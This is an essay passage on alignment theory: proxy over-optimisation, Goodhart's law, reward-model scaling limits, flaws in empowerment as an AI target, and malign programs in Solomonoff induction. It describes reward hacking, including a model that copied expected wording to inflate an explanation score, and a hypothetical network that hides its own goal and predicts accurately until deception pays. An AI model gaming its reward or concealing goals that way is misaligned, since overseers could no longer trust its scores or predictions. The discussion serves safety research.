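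Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Cannell argues that empowerment is a safer target because an AI trying to optimise very specific values in the distant future would suffer badly from the curse. This is a reasonable objection to detailed long-range plans, but the curse applies equally to an estimate of empowerment.

Noise of this kind makes the program overconfident, but its search is still useful. If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of one, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans appears to be 4.6 units better than average but is actually 2.3 units better. Halving the noise raises the actual gain to 2.9 units, so a closer approximation is better in this case.

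The result changes if the errors are rare and large. Suppose a second scorer is exact except for a fault that gives one plan in a thousand a score of 10, whatever its quality. Its average squared error is a tenth of the noisy scorer's. The table shows how much better than average the chosen plan really is.

| Scorer | Average squared error | Best of 10 plans | Best of 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
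| Exact | 0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Noisy | 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Exact apart from the rare fault | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 |

When the program searches ten plans, it almost never finds one that triggers the fault, and the second scorer does nearly as well as the exact one. When it searches 10,000, about ten trigger the fault, so the program picks one of those and does no better than choosing at random. The better of the two approximations therefore depends on how many plans the program searches.

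Goodhart's law is the general form of this problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains why it affects language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Strong optimisation leads to unusual answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the score comes to depend mostly on superficial features.

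*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two each appear 49% of the time, and the third appears 2%. Each answer gets a score that combines its true quality with a spurious feature. The score is positively correlated with quality over ordinary answers, so it would pass a routine check, but the spurious feature gives the rare answer the highest score.

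An inaccurate score is not always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score, however large, leaves the rankings unchanged. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Khalaf and colleagues that optimising an imperfect score can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. It also describes a prompt change that raised a measure of how well a model explained its answers from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

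### How hard can one safely optimise?

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. As they optimised against smaller reward models trained on its preferences, true reward first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the original model is at most

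$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, which measures how hard the developers have optimised. Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a $K$ of about 5.9. With plenty of data, the limit is then $3.4\sigma$, slightly above the 3.2 in the 1,000-plan example.

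The formula implies that extra optimisation stops helping once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. Beyond that point, the search selects for errors. More data raises the limit very slowly, and having 500 times as many comparisons increases the best possible gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, as the proxies. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. When the comparisons contained no noise, the predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak true reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The judge was a model, and human preferences may behave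 differently.

The theory assumes that quality follows a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising the proxy remains useful if extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that this can fail when extreme errors are common enough. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one answer a score of a million, and the original model produces that answer once in a trillion attempts. Raising its frequency to once in 10,000 adds 100 points to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.0025 bits. The other 9,999 answers in 10,000 stay the same, so the model has hardly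 improved. Capping the score prevents this failure, but not the one in the table, where no score exceeds 10.

### Faults that offset each other

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if a system can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal result, meeting more of the others may make the result worse. Suppose only one firm sells a chemical that costs 2 per unit to make and causes pollution damage worth 4 per unit, which the firm does not pay for. The price customers will pay starts at 10 and falls by 1 for every unit sold. The monopolist makes the most profit by selling 4 units, which gives a total benefit of 8 after subtracting production costs and pollution damage. Competition would raise sales to 8 units, and the total benefit would fall to zero because the monopoly would no longer be limiting the pollution.

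The philosopher Julia Staffel asks a similar question about beliefs in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Perfectly rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and no human's beliefs fully do. Staffel argues that coming closer to this ideal can still make beliefs more accurate, but only if they change in the right way.

Suppose someone is 80% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't, so the two add up to 140%. Lowering both by 20 points makes them satisfy the laws of probability exactly and reduces their total squared error whether or not it rains. Lowering only the first, to 40%, also makes them satisfy those laws, but it raises the total squared error from 0.40 to 0.72 if it rains.

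Two of the experiments on empowerment may show the same effect. In one, a more flexible classifier made behaviour worse in Ant. In the other, a crude model of bystanders may have kept Yang and colleagues' assistant from freezing them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in general, though without using the economists' term. In its model, a designer gives an agent an imperfect objective that depends only on outcomes. The paper compares two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about the world, so if it controls a humanoid robot, the robot probably falls over and lies there. The second understands the world perfectly and maximises an arbitrary objective, so it may rearrange everything into something worthless.

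Marklund and colleagues state conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount produces valuable results. Better planning for the same objective therefore makes the outcome worse.

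This is a strong reply to the last step of Cannell's argument. An AI that approximates human empowerment poorly isn't necessarily weak, because it may understand the world very well and still have the wrong target. A selfish AI wouldn't have this problem, since it needs a good estimate only of its own power.

But the theorem does not refute Cannell outright. It concerns cases in which any objective chosen without knowledge of people's wishes leads to a nearly worthless result. Cannell in effect claims that human empowerment is an exception, because it serves people well whatever they want. Whether the theorem applies to his proposal depends on how he answers the objection that people also want to use up some of their power.

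### Power that nobody can use

Exact empowerment has faults beyond the approximation errors discussed so far, and *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* acknowledges some of them. The original definition measures influence over sensor readings, so an agent in a world of text could score highly by finding a command that repeats whatever it types. A robot with a camera could do much the same with a mirror. Cannell therefore prefers to measure influence over the state of the world.

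A harder problem is that channel capacity counts every possible series of actions, including those that nobody could find. Anyone with a keyboard could, in principle, type the secret keys to billions of dollars of other people's cryptocurrency. Cannell notes that this measure therefore counts a person with a keyboard as practically owning that money already.

Suppose that a digital wallet opens when someone types the right 256-bit key and does nothing otherwise. Anyone at the keyboard can produce either of these two outcomes by typing the right sequence, so the exact empowerment is one bit, both for the owner, who knows the key, and for a stranger, who has a one in $2^{256}$ chance of guessing it. Blahut–Arimoto would find this bit, given a large enough table. A program that sampled 1,000 random sequences would almost certainly miss the key and report zero, but this cruder estimate better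 describes how much control the stranger has in practice.

For the owner, random sampling is the worse approximation, because it would miss the owner's key too. Cannell hopes that practical approximations will reduce the problem, but this example suggests that they help only by accident. He also proposes a more principled solution, counting only the actions that an agent could realistically work out. This requires a model of what the agent knows and how well it can reason, and it replaces the original ideal with a different one.

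Another commenter on the essay described an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Encryption turns different inputs into different outputs, so it loses no information, and the person has enormous empowerment. But the person cannot tell which action leads to which future, and so cannot choose between futures.

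A smaller version has 16 unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably produces a different one of 16 outcomes. The person's empowerment is four bits with or without labels, but without them the chance of getting any particular outcome is one in 16. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power depends on how likely people are to achieve each possible goal. With their suggested exponent of two, it is four bits with labels and $\log_2(16\times\frac{1}{16^2})=-4$ bits without them.

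If a strong cipher replaced the 16 buttons, a learned estimate might measure the person's control better than the exact value does. A neural network trained to guess the person's actions from the results would fail, as any feasible attack on the cipher would, so the lower bound on empowerment would be close to zero. Training a better decoder would bring the bound closer to the true capacity but make it a worse measure of what the person would recognise as control.

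The same commenter pointed out that people often want less power than they could have. Someone might not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo, or might worry that power would corrupt them. An AI that maximised exact channel capacity would override both preferences.

### Hostile programs in the universal prior

Solomonoff induction has a rather stranger problem. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued in the blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* that its predictions might come under the control of intelligent beings inside its own hypotheses. The argument runs as follows:

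1. Solomonoff induction considers every program, including short ones that simulate whole universes with simple laws.
2. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes and work out that other worlds use Solomonoff induction to make decisions.
3. These beings could arrange for some easily described part of their universe to display a copy of our data. A short program that simulates their universe and reads out that part would then predict our observations correctly.
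4. At a decisive moment, they could display something false in order to influence what we do.

Such a program matters only if it has a high weight. An honest hypothesis must specify the laws of our universe and where to find the data, for example the output of one camera. The beings can choose a place for their output that is easy to describe, and they can concentrate on the predictors whose decisions matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest program needs 400 bits for the laws of physics and 300 to locate the camera. A hostile one needs 400 bits for its own laws, 50 for the place to read, and the equivalent of another 150 because the beings divide their efforts among many targets. The hostile program then has $2^{100}$ times the weight of the honest one.

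Nobody knows the actual numbers, and they depend on the choice of universal machine. The beings might also never evolve, or might have no interest in other worlds. But Christiano's argument requires only that hostile programs outweigh honest ones among those that fit the data, not that most programs be hostile.

The regret bound gives some protection. In the example, Solomonoff induction can lose at most 700 bits in total compared with the honest program, and a hostile program that makes a false prediction with certainty is eliminated as soon as the truth comes out. But a single false prediction can be disastrous, and the bound does not prevent one at a moment someone else chooses. Just before the truth comes out, Solomonoff induction would give it a probability of about $2^{-100}$ and so lose about 100 bits, well within the limit. Earlier data would not help, because both programs had predicted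 it equally well.

One response is to act only when the leading hypotheses agree, and to ask for help otherwise. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda describe a system that imitates a person this way, and prove that it asks less often over time. But the correct hypothesis has to be among those the system consults. In the example above, it would have to consult programs $2^{100}$ times less likely than the most likely one, which could mean asking about almost everything for a very long time.

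Most bounded versions of Solomonoff induction exclude such beings or give them little weight. Context tree weighting predicts from the last few digits, and none of its trees can simulate a civilisation. A mixture of programs with tight limits on length and running time also excludes simulated universes. The Speed Prior allows them but penalises their running time. Taking $10^{50}$ steps lowers a program's weight as much as 166 extra bits of length would. A program that simulated all of physics only to predict the data would be penalised by a similar amount, while a simple statistical model of the data would be penalised very little.

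In these cases, a cruder approximation is safer from this attack, but it misses patterns the full method would learn. Raising the limits on program length and running time would bring the predictions closer to those of Solomonoff induction, but at some point the approximation would also include the hostile programs.

The danger is harder to assess for large neural networks. They are far too small to simulate a universe, but training could still produce a network that pursues a goal of its own and predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve that goal. How likely this is depends on which networks training tends to find, and that can't be determined from the weights Solomonoff's prior assigns to programs.
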